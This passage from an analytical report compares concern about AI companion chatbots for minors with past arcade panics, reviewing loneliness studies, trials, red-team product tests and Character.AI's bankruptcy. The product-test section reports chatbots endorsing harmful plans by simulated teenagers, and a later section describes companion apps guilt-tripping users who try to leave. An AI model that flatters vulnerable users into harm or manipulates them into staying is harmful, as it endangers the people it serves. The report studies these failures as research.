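In the first case, a ban would have had no effect on loneliness. In the second, it would have kept 60 teenagers from becoming lonely, and in the third it would have left 30 more lonely. The three cases would look the same in a survey taken on a single day. Another event, such as moving to a new school, could also make a teenager both lonelier and more likely to try a chatbot.

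Zhang and colleagues found a link like the one in Gallup's survey, but it depended on the kind of use. Overall, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being. But people who used it for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or told it a great deal about themselves. People with smaller social networks were more likely to say companionship was their main reason for using it, which fits the idea that loneliness comes first, but the effect was tiny. Network size, age, gender and the other factors in that analysis together explained only about 3% of the variation in that answer.

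Researchers have to survey the same people more than once to find out whether loneliness or companion use comes first. If people who are lonely in January use companions more by June, loneliness is probably leading them to the chatbots. If people who use companions in January become lonelier by June than nonusers who started out equally lonely, the chatbots may be making them lonelier.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) took this approach with more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. The researchers also recorded major life events, which helps account for outside causes. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), chatbots did not make people less lonely. The newspaper's headline makes the stronger claim that talking to a chatbot will make a person lonelier.

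This result is evidence against companies' claims that companions cure loneliness. It doesn't settle the argument over minors, because everyone in the study was an adult. A similar study of 13- to 17-year-olds would be more useful than another survey of how many have tried a companion.

### Teenagers who say they rely on chatbots too much

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for emotional support or creative play and then found it hard to stop. They wrote about losing sleep, falling behind at school and drifting away from people. Some quit after recognizing the harm or getting more involved in life offline, and others quit because changes to the service annoyed them.

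These accounts show that the problem exists and what it is like, but not how common it is. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict," "obsess" and "unhealthy," so happy users were unlikely to appear. The forum had more than 2.5 million members, and nobody knows how many were teenagers. Egli and Meyers' estimate that 10% of arcade players had compulsive habits is cruder in most ways, but it is at least a proportion of the players they surveyed.

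*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) is a larger study, based on 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as likely to be by teenagers. The posts described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations as well as dependence. Users who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation or grief. If that is common, the notices that all twelve state laws require may do little for the most attached teenagers, since they already know they are talking to a machine.

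Surveys are poor at detecting deaths, the gravest harm, because deaths are rare and people who have died cannot be surveyed. They are better at measuring milder harms, and if the forecast that this alarm will pass is right, researchers should find few such harms. Arcade researchers found little harm among most players within about two years of the scare's peak. Chatbot researchers already have much larger samples but no comparable result, partly because their question is harder. Brooks could ask children whether they skipped school, but few teenagers could say whether they would have been less lonely without a chatbot.

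### What the public wants

Nobody seems to have asked the public a comparable question about barring minors in both periods, so polls cannot show whether alarm is more widespread today than it was in 1982. The local votes in Los Angeles and Marshfield give only a rough idea of earlier opinion, because they were about bans for all ages and took place where the issue had already reached the ballot.

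The results of a poll on AI companions would depend on its wording, as the results of the surveys of use do. More people would probably support keeping children away from chatbots that simulate a romantic partner than would support having to show identification before using ChatGPT, yet the GUARD Act would require both.

Many of the adults answering such a poll would be users. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI systems such as ChatGPT. If familiarity reduces alarm, as it seems to have done with earlier technologies, support for restrictions should weaken as that share grows. Support for restrictions on minors might not weaken much, since many adults who drink still support a minimum drinking age.

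## Experiments and product tests

Surveys show that young people who use AI for company tend to be lonelier, but they don't show whether chatbots are the cause. Experiments can, because the researchers decide who uses the product. So far, trials with adults have found small effects on loneliness or none, as the forecast would suggest. But nobody appears to have run such a trial of AI companions with minors, and researchers who posed as troubled teenagers have received some very bad replies from chatbots.

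### Children's play after a video game

Joel Cooper and Diane Mackie's *Video Games and Aggression in Children* (1986) describes an experiment with 84 fifth-graders in same-sex pairs. One child in each pair played a game for eight minutes while the partner watched. The game was either a video game that other children had rated as aggressive, a milder video game, or a maze puzzle without a screen. Each child then played alone in another room for eight minutes and could give rewards and punishments to another child.

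Girls played more aggressively after playing or watching the aggressive game. Boys, who were the arcades' main customers, did not. Neither group gave more punishments, the measure closest to hurting someone, so the experiment provided little support for the fear that the games made children dangerous.

Other experiments of the late 1980s had mixed results. In 1987 Steven Silvern and Peter Williamson observed children aged four to six at play and saw more aggression after playing Space Invaders, but also after watching a Road Runner cartoon. At least one later review counted Cooper and Mackie's experiment among those that found no link, despite the result for girls.

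### Violent games since then

As games became more realistic, research on their effects grew, and so did the dispute over it. *Video Games and Aggressive Thoughts, Feelings, and Behavior* (Anderson and Dill, 2000) found that people who played more violent games reported more aggression and delinquency. In the laboratory, students who had just played a violent game gave an opponent longer blasts of noise. Critics doubt that this measure predicts much about fights outside the laboratory.

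The Centre for Educational Neuroscience's *Violent video games make children more violent* (2021) describes the link as well supported and cites an analysis of 98 studies with 36,965 participants. But the effects are small. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 long-term studies and found that playing violent games predicted later physical aggression with a standardized effect of about 0.08, after adjusting for other influences. Christopher Ferguson, a leading skeptic, combined about 100 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of about 0.06. By either estimate, games account for around 1% or less of the differences in aggression among young people.

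The two camps therefore nearly agree on the size of the effect but disagree about what it means. One side thinks a small effect matters when millions of children play, while the other thinks it could come from flaws in the studies. *Viewpoints and flashpoints in the study of video game violence and aggression* traces part of the disagreement to training: Ferguson and other skeptics often come from clinical or public health work, prefer to study representative samples of children outside the laboratory, and check the results against crime figures.

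The claim that games make children violent was exaggerated, but it took researchers decades to get that far, and some still dispute it.

### Why a companion is harder to test than a game

Every Pac-Man player got the same maze and the same four ghosts. The ghosts reacted to the same moves in the same way, so skilled players memorized routes. A researcher could therefore watch a game once, rate it as violent or mild, and know what every child in the experiment would see.

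A companion's replies depend on the user and often on earlier conversations, so a cheerful teenager and a despairing one can have very different experiences with the same app. An average result is therefore less informative for a companion than for a game, because the users at greatest risk may also get the most dangerous replies.

This adaptability can also help. A companion's replies can make a suicidal teenager feel worse, but they can also suggest calling a parent.

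Chatbots also keep changing, whereas a Pac-Man machine from 1982 still runs the same game, so the old studies still describe it. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and a test from the previous year may describe something that nobody can use anymore.

### Trials with adults

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

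The most worrying result was that heavy users finished the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked. People having a bad month may have turned to ChatGPT more because of it, and adjusting for how lonely they were at the start does not rule that out. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Participants used it for an average of only about five minutes a day.

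Four of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the answer, as Atari had in the arcade research. However, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's accompanying paper, notes that the team registered its questions and hypotheses in advance. That makes it harder to report only the flattering results.

A British trial came closer to testing companionship itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal calculations to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Replies from the warm versions included jokes, claims of past experiences, and expressions of emotion and of interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 adults to use one version for five to ten minutes every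 weekday over four weeks.

At first, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion. For roughly every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one for every 11.

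That looks like the start of a habit, but the researchers found no harm to health from it. After a month, the warm and cold groups did not differ in loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, apparently because the political conversations had helped.

Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to most results, although participants noticed that it could remember. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend giving users control over a companion's memory, and New York's law limits what a chatbot may recall. Judging by this trial, those measures would do less to prevent attachment than making chatbots less warm. The trial can't show which part of the warmth mattered, so it only loosely supports New York's rule against claiming to have feelings.

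In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a dedicated companion app, or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is good evidence that an ordinary adult can try a companion without getting hooked, but weaker evidence about people who seek one out because they are lonely.

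### What a chatbot replaces

Two 2026 trials compared chatbots with human company or took chatbots away. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-year university students. For two weeks, each student texted an unfamiliar student, chatted with a supportive chatbot named Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, and the researchers stress that they found no sign of harm.

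In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely by about 0.10 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between people. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

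These participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and information. Some said that, without it, they asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have typed. So a chatbot may slightly reduce human contact even if it never acts as a friend, and a law on AI companions would not prevent that.

The result needs to be replicated, because all the participants knew how long they had to give up AI and may have expected two weeks without it to make them more sociable. The difference was still there two weeks later, but by then about 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the one-day group had stopped answering.

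### Evidence that chatbots help

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built to improve health. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomized trials with 29,637 participants, mostly aged 15 to 39. On average, the chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations, so a typical person with a chatbot ended up less distressed than about 64% of the people without one. Depression, anxiety and stress all improved.

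This effect is several times as large as the harm that Zhao and colleagues' trial implies, but it comes from different products. Many of the chatbots chose their replies from prepared material. Results for those that generate new text, as companions do, were promising but inconclusive. Some comparison groups were on a waiting list and received no help.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a newer trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, finds that students who used the app reported more resilience, but that it had no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)* finds that some programs eased adolescents' symptoms in the short term, but that nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

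Companions may have benefits that these trials did not measure. Yu and colleagues showed parents and psychology experts real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Both groups thought age-appropriate characters could help teenagers practice relationships and learn about boundaries.

Lawmakers could easily ban helpful products along with harmful ones. The House text of the GUARD Act counts a chatbot designed to simulate therapy as a companion, so it could keep minors from using some of the products with the best evidence of benefit.

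### One experiment with adolescents

In the nearest thing to a companion trial with minors, participants read chatbot conversations instead of chatting themselves. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and was proud of the student. In the other, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings.

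More of the adolescents preferred the warm chatbot than the plain one, while their parents were more likely than the adolescents to prefer the plain one. The adolescents rated the warm chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness, compared with 2.83 for the plain one, and trusted it slightly more. Those who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other adolescents.

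This suggests that unhappy teenagers are drawn to companions, which would explain at least part of the link surveys find between companion use and loneliness. It doesn't show what happens to them afterward. Kim and colleagues also conclude that adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, which would mean that a plainer chatbot is just as helpful. But the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust.

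### Researchers posing as teenagers

Researchers can pose as children to test a chatbot's replies without putting a real child at risk. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) played three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, several therapy apps, two Character.AI characters, and the companions Replika and Nomi. Each teenager asked the chatbot to support two bad ideas.

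| Idea | Chatbots that supported it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Staying in a bedroom for a month without human contact | 9 |
| Dropping out of high school | 4 |
| Joining AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| Dating a 24-year-old teacher at the age of 14 | 3 |
| Taking a knife to school | 1 |
| Trying cocaine | 0 |

Clark gives the total as 19 out of 60, though these figures add up to 20. The companions did worst. Nomi supported five of the six ideas and Replika three, while ChatGPT and Gemini supported one each.

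All ten chatbots firmly opposed self-harm when the teenager mentioned it explicitly. The three that responded favorably to the idea of "eternity" apparently did so without detecting that it meant suicide. Six of the ten did not suggest that the boy tell an adult about the teacher. These failures are serious because a teenager in trouble may well hint at a problem instead of naming it.

Clark pressed each chatbot for a clear answer and praised it for being supportive, which probably made agreement more likely. The test therefore shows what these products could do but doesn't measure how often they do it. Real teenagers have also reported such replies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

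Other testers got similar results in 2025. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ChatGPT 20 prepared prompts from each of three fictional 13-year-olds and got harmful advice about half the time. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* puts the rate at 44% for the fictional teenager who was self-harming. Robb, presenting Common Sense Media's tests of companions, says that testers easily obtained sexually explicit exchanges, even on platforms marketed to teenagers.

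In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the risk to teenagers as "unacceptable," but acknowledged that chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide. When it announced the results, Common Sense Media (2025) said that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI still consistently failed to recognize conditions that affect one in five young people. Meta replied that the tests came before important safety updates, according to Education Week (2025). Common Sense Media has a stake in the results because it also campaigns for stricter laws, but others can easily check the conversations.

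Much of this evidence is already out of date. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o, which Fang and colleagues used, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these product tests. Character.AI has stopped offering minors open-ended chat. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* comes closest to a retest. It compares newer chatbots with earlier versions and reports significant improvement when a simulated teenager talks about suicide directly. No 2026 retest of Replika, Nomi or similar companions seems to be available, though anyone could easily run one by sending the same prompts again.

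### When a user tries to leave

AI companions can make leaving feel unkind, whereas an arcade game could display "Game Over" and wait for another coin. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used guilt or similar tactics when users tried to say goodbye. These tactics increased engagement.

The people interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described the same pressure over longer periods. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Others felt responsible for their companion's feelings and found it hard to end the relationship, or ended it and went back. Interviews like these can't show how common the problem is.

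Making the chatbot cold is not a good solution either. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their AI. Among those who used the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The best farewell is probably a friendly one that lets the user go, and companies could offer this without removing anything users value.

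### Is research on course to find little harm?

The comparison with video games probably holds for the average adult. Ferguson's correlation of 0.06 between games and aggression is equivalent to a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. Loneliness fell by a similarly small amount among people who gave up AI for two weeks. If trials keep finding effects this small, researchers may spend years arguing over whether they matter, as they have with games.

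The results for the average adult may not apply to a lonely 14-year-old who spends hours a day with a companion. Most trials of chatbots as company involved only a few minutes of use a day, and none lasted more than about a month. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that researchers have documented dependence and the displacement of human contact in some groups of users, but have not yet measured how much chatbots cause either one across the population.

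Trials also will not settle whether companions cause deaths. If one in 20,000 teenagers died by suicide each year, the expected number of deaths in a year-long trial of 2,000 teenagers would be 0.1. Even if companions doubled the risk, the trial would most likely record none. Product tests are more useful here, because a company can correct a dangerous reply without waiting for proof that it has caused a death. The arcade precedent is also weakest for these tests, since arcade researchers never found anything comparable to a machine that encouraged a depressed girl to cut off all human contact.

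The most useful next experiment would be a version of Zhao and colleagues' trial with teenagers who already use companions. Giving a companion to a child who did not have one would be hard to justify, but it would be much easier to justify asking existing users to stop for two weeks, with their parents' consent and someone checking on them. If even the loneliest of them felt no better without their companions, the forecast would look much stronger. If they felt clearly better, that would seriously weaken the forecast, and if they felt worse, it would seriously weaken the case for a ban.

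## Market figures: what recovered and why

Technology and competition explain the games trade's booms and declines better than alarm does, though the forecast assumes that the trade recovered once people stopped worrying. Home video games recovered and eventually far outsold the consoles of 1982, but arcades did not recover. Pinball's postwar boom came while the game was still illegal in New York and Los Angeles. Character.AI went bankrupt less than a year after it ended open-ended chat for minors, but it had been spending far more than it earned long before that change.

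### Pinball sales during and after the bans

Yearly totals for the pinball industry are hard to find, but sales of individual machines give a rough picture. The Strong National Museum of Play says that Ballyhoo, released in 1932, sold more than 50,000 units, about as many as Baffle Ball the year before. In 1942 manufacturers stopped making pinball machines because they had converted their assembly lines to war production, so a fall in sales after the New York raids would be weak evidence of the ban's effect.

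Pinball flourished again in the postwar economic boom, about thirty years before New York legalized it. The 1970s boom also began before the repeal. In 1975 Bally had a big hit with Wizard, a machine based on the film *Tommy*. The repeal was probably more a result of pinball's popularity than a cause of it, since a thriving trade gave the city council something to tax.

By 1981, five years after New York's vote, video games were forcing pinball out of the arcades. The Addams Family, released in the early 1990s, became the best-selling pinball machine of the electronic era with just over 20,000 units, less than half of Ballyhoo's total. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because Ballyhoo was a much simpler machine. Williams, one of the largest manufacturers, closed its pinball division in 1999. A smaller trade survives, and Stern and Jersey Jack Pinball still make new machines.

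Pinball did well under the bans and badly after they ended, but it would be wrong to credit the bans for its success or blame legalization for its decline. A forecaster who looked only at sales might make that mistake.

### Arcade takings and console sales in 1982

Americans put about $5 billion in quarters into a million video-game machines in 1982, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. That comes to 20 billion games, or about 55 a day on each machine. The figures are suspiciously round, but they give an idea of the scale.

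Sales of home games grew even faster. Multinational Monitor, citing a trade association, put them at 400,000 units in 1979, 2.2 million in 1980, about twice that in 1981, and 8 million in 1982. These were sales to dealers, so they included consoles that shops had not yet sold. The magazine apparently published the 1982 figure before the year ended, in which case the figure also included an estimate of Christmas sales.

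Console sales nearly doubled in the year the alarm peaked, as millions of families brought the games home. Some parents may have preferred a console because it kept their children out of the arcades.

### Why the market crashed

The boom ended in 1983. *The Ratings Game, Part 1*, a history of the later fight over video-game ratings, says that by the start of 1984 the arcade market was much smaller and the home-console market was "effectively destroyed."

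Consoles did worse than arcades in the crash, even though towns' zoning rules and age limits did not apply to consoles at home. Local restrictions could ruin a particular arcade, as Aladdin's Castle feared in Mesquite, but they are a poor explanation for the national collapse.

Oversupply is a better explanation. By the trade association's figures, manufacturers had sold dealers about 15 million home units in four years, and they would have needed millions of new customers each year to maintain that pace. They also sold 55 million cartridges in 1982. Arcade machines had also multiplied in places like Lexington, Kentucky, so each new one increasingly took business from the others.

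Nintendo's later strategy also suggests that oversupply caused the crash. According to *The Ratings Game*, Nintendo's executives studied what Atari had done right and wrong, then decided which companies could make games for their console and how many cartridges each could manufacture. But Nintendo also profited from this control by taking a cut of every game, so the policy does not prove that oversupply was the cause.

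Home computers took some of the customers, and the Commodore 64 became the most important machine for playing games at home in the mid-1980s. But the computer game market was only a small fraction of the old cartridge market, so computer games cannot have replaced most of the lost cartridge sales. Many people must have stopped buying games or bought far fewer.

The market most likely collapsed in 1983 because companies had made too many machines and games for a craze that was ending, while computers drew away some of the remaining players. The alarm might also have put off some parents, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause, since the warnings were loudest in 1982 and had no visible effect on sales that year.

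### What came back

Nintendo brought its console to North America in late 1985. Sales picked up in 1987, and by the end of the decade the console was in a larger share of homes than the leading Atari console had ever been. By 1992 Nintendo's rival Sega was selling almost as well.

Arcades continued on a smaller scale. They had graphics that home consoles could not match, and *Mortal Kombat* was their biggest hit of 1992. But its makers then released it for the main Sega and Nintendo consoles, and players bought about three million cartridges in two months. Once people could play much the same game at home, they had less reason to go out and pay for each turn. Reason writes that arcades have now "virtually disappeared."

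Whether the trade recovered therefore depends on which businesses one counts. It had not recovered for the owner of a closed arcade, but it had for a company that made games for any screen. In 2013, *Grand Theft Auto V* took in more than $1 billion in three days.

Public concern about the content of games faded as sales collapsed and returned along with the consoles, so the forecast is also partly wrong to assume that the alarm passed and sales then recovered. *The Ratings Game* argues that tasteless games such as *Custer's Revenge*, which sold about 80,000 copies, would probably have led to serious calls for legislation if the market had not crashed first. When the Senate held hearings in 1993, games were selling better than ever. Concern seems to have followed sales, probably because people rarely campaign against a product that few children use.

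If that pattern holds for AI companions, alarm about them could fade when their use falls, even if it is still unclear whether they were harmful, and could return if use recovers.

### Character.AI's users and revenue after the age limit

Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*. That November it ended open-ended chat for minors and planned to offer them videos, stories and streams instead (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026 its chief executive told a bankruptcy court that it had about 12 million monthly users, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026).

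That is a fall of 40%, but the age limit probably accounts for only part of it. *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a copy on techyes.pages.dev of a report in The Verge, reports that the company's previous chief executive had said fewer than 10% of users gave an age under 18. On that figure, the app had fewer than 2 million declared minors, so even if all of them had left, they would make up at most a quarter of the 8 million lost users.

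The rest were adults, or minors who had claimed to be adults. Adults had their own reasons to leave. In May 2026 404 Media reported that users were almost uniformly furious about new limits on free use. The company had also introduced advertising and moved to cheaper models. The two user counts also may not be comparable, because the court filing doesn't say when the company measured the 12 million.

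Revenue rose in the same period. Monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and monthly subscription revenue grew from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. The company took in $5.3 million that month, its highest monthly total up to then, nine months after the age limit took full effect. It might have earned more with minors on the app, but losing them did not cause its income to collapse.

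Character.AI's trouble was its spending. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the company's total spending on computing and staff for the first eight months of 2026. The table shows the monthly averages beside August revenue.

| Item, 2026 | Per month |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions (August) | $2.8 million |
| Advertising (August) | $2.5 million |
| Computing (average, January to August) | −$7.0 million |
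| Salaries and benefits (average, January to August) | −$2.5 million |
| Balance before any other cost | −$4.2 million |
| Operating loss the company reported | −$8 million to −$9 million |

Without any legal costs, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month on computers and staff. This fits the company's own explanation that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them, as summarized in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs.

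The alarm probably did more damage by frightening investors. Dupré notes that Character.AI was worth more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Such companies depend on new investment until they can cover their costs, and Rijo says lawsuits and regulators drove investors away. Unlike an arcade, which would have closed quickly if it lost money every month, a chatbot company can lose money for years as long as investors believe in its future. Bad publicity can therefore put it out of business even if its customers stay.

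The app may still survive. In October the company warned, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), that it would shut the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. On December 2 it announced that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.ai's technology. The court still has to approve both deals, and a hearing is due on December 7 and 8.

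### How much companion companies depend on minors

The under-10% figure is almost certainly too low, because it relies on the ages users gave. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily young people could sign up with a false age and notes that they shared their characters and funny conversations on TikTok. Dataconomy (2025) adds that use by minors had already fallen after earlier safeguards, such as filtered characters and tools for parents. Some of those teenagers may have left, and others may have opened new accounts that listed them as adults.

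*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that, among chatbots whose descriptions gave an age, 21% of the popular ones and 28% of a more general sample included a character aged 13 to 17. This suggests a young audience, but only weakly, since adults write stories about teenagers and teenagers often prefer older characters.

Minors probably add more to user numbers than to revenue. Many teenagers have no credit card, so they are more useful for advertising than for subscriptions. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Replika earns $24 million to $30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users, all from subscriptions. That is at least $1 per user per month, compared with about 44 cents at Character.AI in August 2026. A companion company can apparently earn more from a small paying audience than from a large young one.

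The terms of the Character.AI sale support the same conclusion. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will take over existing users' accounts and chat histories, except those of anyone under 18. The buyer was willing to pay $32 million without them. But excluding them may not have been purely a business decision, because dozens of state attorneys general had told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy.

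Arcades, by contrast, depended on the young, which helps explain why the trade fought age limits in court while Character.AI imposed one on itself.

### Did teenagers move to general-purpose chatbots?

Teenagers who lost access to Character.AI could switch to another product even more easily than Singapore's arcade players did, because ChatGPT and Gemini are free and already on many of their phones. But no one seems to have counted how many switched.

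Overall user figures cannot show whether Character.AI's missing users moved to other chatbots. Fortune (2026) put ChatGPT at an estimated 810 million monthly users in late 2025 and Gemini at 750 million in early 2026. If all 8 million had moved to ChatGPT, they would have added only 1% to its total. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the number of Americans using chatbot apps each day fell by 1.5% in April 2026 but was still 3.8% higher than in February. Changes of that size happen for many reasons, and the figures don't separate minors from adults.

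Traffic to Character.AI would be better evidence. The website had about 184 million visits a month around the time of the ban, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. A later count by the same method, broken down by age, would show how many young people had left, but researchers would have to ask them where they went.

Some young users' online posts suggest that demand did not disappear. Namvarpour and colleagues found users who supported protection for minors but saw a sudden, complete ban as the loss of something that helped them cope. These users wanted time to adjust and an alternative. RAND's finding that young people increasingly ask chatbots for mental health advice also makes it likely that many moved to other companies' chatbots. If so, the main effect of the age limit was to change which company's chatbot they confided in.

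### The cost of compliance

Age limits cost arcade owners money mainly by turning away customers. Aladdin's Castle estimated that the Mesquite rule would cost a single arcade $43,680 a year, more than twice the profit it expected without the rule. The company was suing the city and may have overstated the loss, but even half that amount would have wiped out the profit. Enforcing the rule cost almost nothing. School-hours rules cost owners less than age limits because they kept children out when arcades were quietest.

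A chatbot company loses less revenue from minors but must spend more to identify them. Sacra says Character.AI planned to check ages by face scan or government ID. Such checks can also drive away legitimate users. Namvarpour and colleagues quote one user who feared being hacked or identified and quit after the platform asked for a face scan.

Laws such as California's also require risk assessments and audits, whose cost depends more on the product than on the number of users. If they cost a company $500,000 a year, ChatGPT would pay less than a tenth of a cent per monthly user. Replika would pay 25 cents per user, or about 2% of its revenue, which it could probably afford. A start-up with 20,000 users would pay $25 per user.

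Such rules therefore favor the largest companies, as arcade zoning favored established owners. If a few general-purpose chatbots replaced the dedicated companion apps, the industry could grow even as many of its companies failed.

### What a recovery would show

Sales measure how much people want a product, not whether it is good for children, and people often want things that harm them. *Custer's Revenge* made money because it was offensive. Pinball prospered after the war both as a harmless pastime and as a way to gamble, on machines that awarded hundreds of free games.

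If Character.AI went bankrupt, that would be equally weak evidence about whether AI companions are dangerous, because the company could lose money even if every conversation on its platform were harmless. Similarly, many arcades that closed in 1983 had probably never hurt anyone.

A recovery would be more informative if minors returned to much the same product and researchers found that they came to no more harm than other teenagers. If companies recovered by removing the features people had complained about, or by serving only adults, their success would suggest that they could afford the restrictions. The arcade trade had warned the Supreme Court that an age limit would cripple it. If Character.AI's new owner can make a profit without minors, companion companies will find it harder to make the same claim.
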